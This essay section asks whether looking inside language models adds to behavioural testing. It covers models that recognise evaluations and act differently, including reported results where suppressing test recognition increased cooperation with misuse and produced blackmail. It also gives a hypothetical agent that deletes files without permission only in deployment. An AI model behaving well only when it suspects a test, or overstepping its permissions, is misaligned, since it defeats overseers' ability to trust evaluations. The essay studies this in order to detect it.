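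Grzankowski's best real example is a study of GPT-2 Small by Wang and colleagues. When a sentence starts with John and Mary going shopping and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model supplies "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit that finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one left over. Grzankowski concludes that the model isn't using any knowledge of what giving involves.

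The discovery also suggests a new behavioural test, using a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the shops. John told Mary that Tom had given the milk to". John and Mary each appear twice, so the rule would output "Tom", which would mean that Tom had given the milk to himself. Other parts of the model might prevent this mistake, but a researcher who knows the circuit would know to test for it. Here the internal analysis directs the behavioural study, which is the reverse of the direction claim.

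Grzankowski also imagines two mortgage models that reject every Hispanic American applicant. One uses a financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with ethnicity, while the other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses that. He thinks a bank should shut both down, but that the second is worse because it implements bigotry. A behavioural researcher could tell them apart by varying ethnicity and the irrelevant property independently, but would first have to guess what the property was, and looking inside the model might suggest it.

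Grzankowski's view fits the supplement claim, since he values behavioural tests but denies that they are enough. So does the view of Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation* that internal analysis can find the cause of a fault, detect a faulty process behind an acceptable answer, and predict problems, as long as its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

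### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural testing relies on a system acting in much the same way when nobody is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of recognising evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Someone comparing the model's test results from the beginning and end of such a run could mistake its increased recognition of tests for better behaviour.

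Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats this count as a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time. Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test is more informative. When researchers asked 12 models about material from 13 benchmarks, the models told tests from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use, so guessing would give 0.5. This measures the ability purely from behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a model uses the ability when nobody asks.

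Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the activations of six open models. For each model, they computed a direction by averaging the differences in activations between the two prompts in each of 16 pairs, taken from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in a pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the direction separated real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign that the model had recognised a test.

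The internal score also did not predict which answers would contain such a sign. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. But pushing activations towards the "evaluator" end made some models mention testing more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by as much as 1.5 in one model and by about 0.2 in another.

These results are suggestive, but the benchmark questions and real conversations also differed in topic, style and length. The matched pairs make it less likely that the direction reflects only those differences. The steering result is also limited, because getting a model to talk about tests doesn't show that steering changes how it behaves in them.

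Anthropic measured behaviour more directly for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, by inhibiting the model's internal representations of being in a test and running automated audits. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, but most other results changed little. According to a summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, suppressing recognition of tests also sometimes increased misaligned responses in an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the staged blackmail scenario, removing the directions for words like "fake" also produced some blackmail.

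Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave worse in real use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real request. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

Invented figures show how a researcher might do it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which the model cooperates.

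| Interpretation | Obvious test | Obvious test, recognition inhibited | Realistic request | Realistic request, recognition inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Suspicion helps it recognise real misuse too | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The interpretations imply different behaviour only on realistic requests, when nobody has altered the model's recognition. So in principle, a researcher could choose between them by measuring behaviour, without examining the model's internals. But it is hard to write requests that the model would treat the same way as real ones. If it cooperates with 2% of them, it may be recognising misuse, or the requests may be unconvincing. A developer could compare the results with records of actual misuse, but those exist only after release, and the people in them may ask for different things than the researcher did.

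Behavioural study alone could therefore have found that models can recognise tests, that they increasingly say they are being tested, and that their behaviour changes when a test becomes more realistic. But it could not have kept the prompt fixed while changing only the model's response to signs of testing. The internal experiment comes closer to doing this, though inhibiting a representation may also affect the model's ability to recognise fiction or misuse. Mowshowitz reports that the steering reduced Opus 4.6's statements about being tested but had less effect on its unstated recognition of tests. Researchers should also inhibit unrelated directions by the same amount, to check that the behaviour didn't change simply because the intervention damaged the model.

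### An agent that fails only in deployment

Suppose a company uses a language model agent to clear old files from its servers. The agent must ask permission before deleting any file that someone has changed in the past month. It always asks in 1,000 tests, but in 12 of its first 400 jobs in deployment, it deletes recently changed files without asking.

There are at least three possible causes. The agent may ask for permission only when it recognises a test. It may instead misread its own notes, which it keeps between jobs in deployment but doesn't have when a test begins. After a manager approves one deletion, it writes "deletion approved", which it later takes as permission for everything. Or it may misread the notes only when it doesn't suspect a test, because suspicion makes it check what each note refers to.

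A behavioural researcher measures how often the agent deletes without asking as the conditions change. Each cause predicts a different pattern of failures:

| Cause | Notes added to the test | Signs of testing removed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only when it recognises a test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misreads its notes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misreads its notes unless it suspects a test | No | No | Yes |

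If the third cause is the real one, a researcher who makes one change at a time will find nothing. The researcher also needs enough runs to see a failure. If the agent fails 3% of the time, there is a 5% chance that 100 runs will show no failures, and if it fails once in 1,000 jobs, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will show none. The results may also mislead if the researcher has overlooked some sign of testing, such as unusually tidy file names.

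A researcher who studies internals would record the activations just before each deletion. One probe might estimate whether the agent treats the deletion as approved, and another whether it recognises a test. If the third cause is correct, then in a test that includes the notes, suppressing the agent's recognition of the test should make it delete without asking. Reducing the "approved" signal should make it ask again. That signal might also rise in runs where the agent still asks, and the researcher could then anticipate a failure too rare to have appeared yet.

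But the researcher can't discover any of that by analysing the original tests, because they contain no notes to misread. The probe for approval might also detect only whether a note is present. Because the agent changes its files and they affect what it does next, editing activations during a replay of a saved job can't show whether one wrong deletion leads to a misleading note and then to more deletions.

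The company would do best to start with the 12 failed jobs. Their records would show that the agent had old notes each time, so both researchers would know to include old notes in their tests. Writing notes that name the approved file might then stop the deletions, and nobody would need a probe to confirm that. But if the agent checked its notes because it suspected a test, the company also has reason to doubt the results of its other safety tests. A probe for test recognition that had held up in these experiments could help the company decide which safety tests to repeat.
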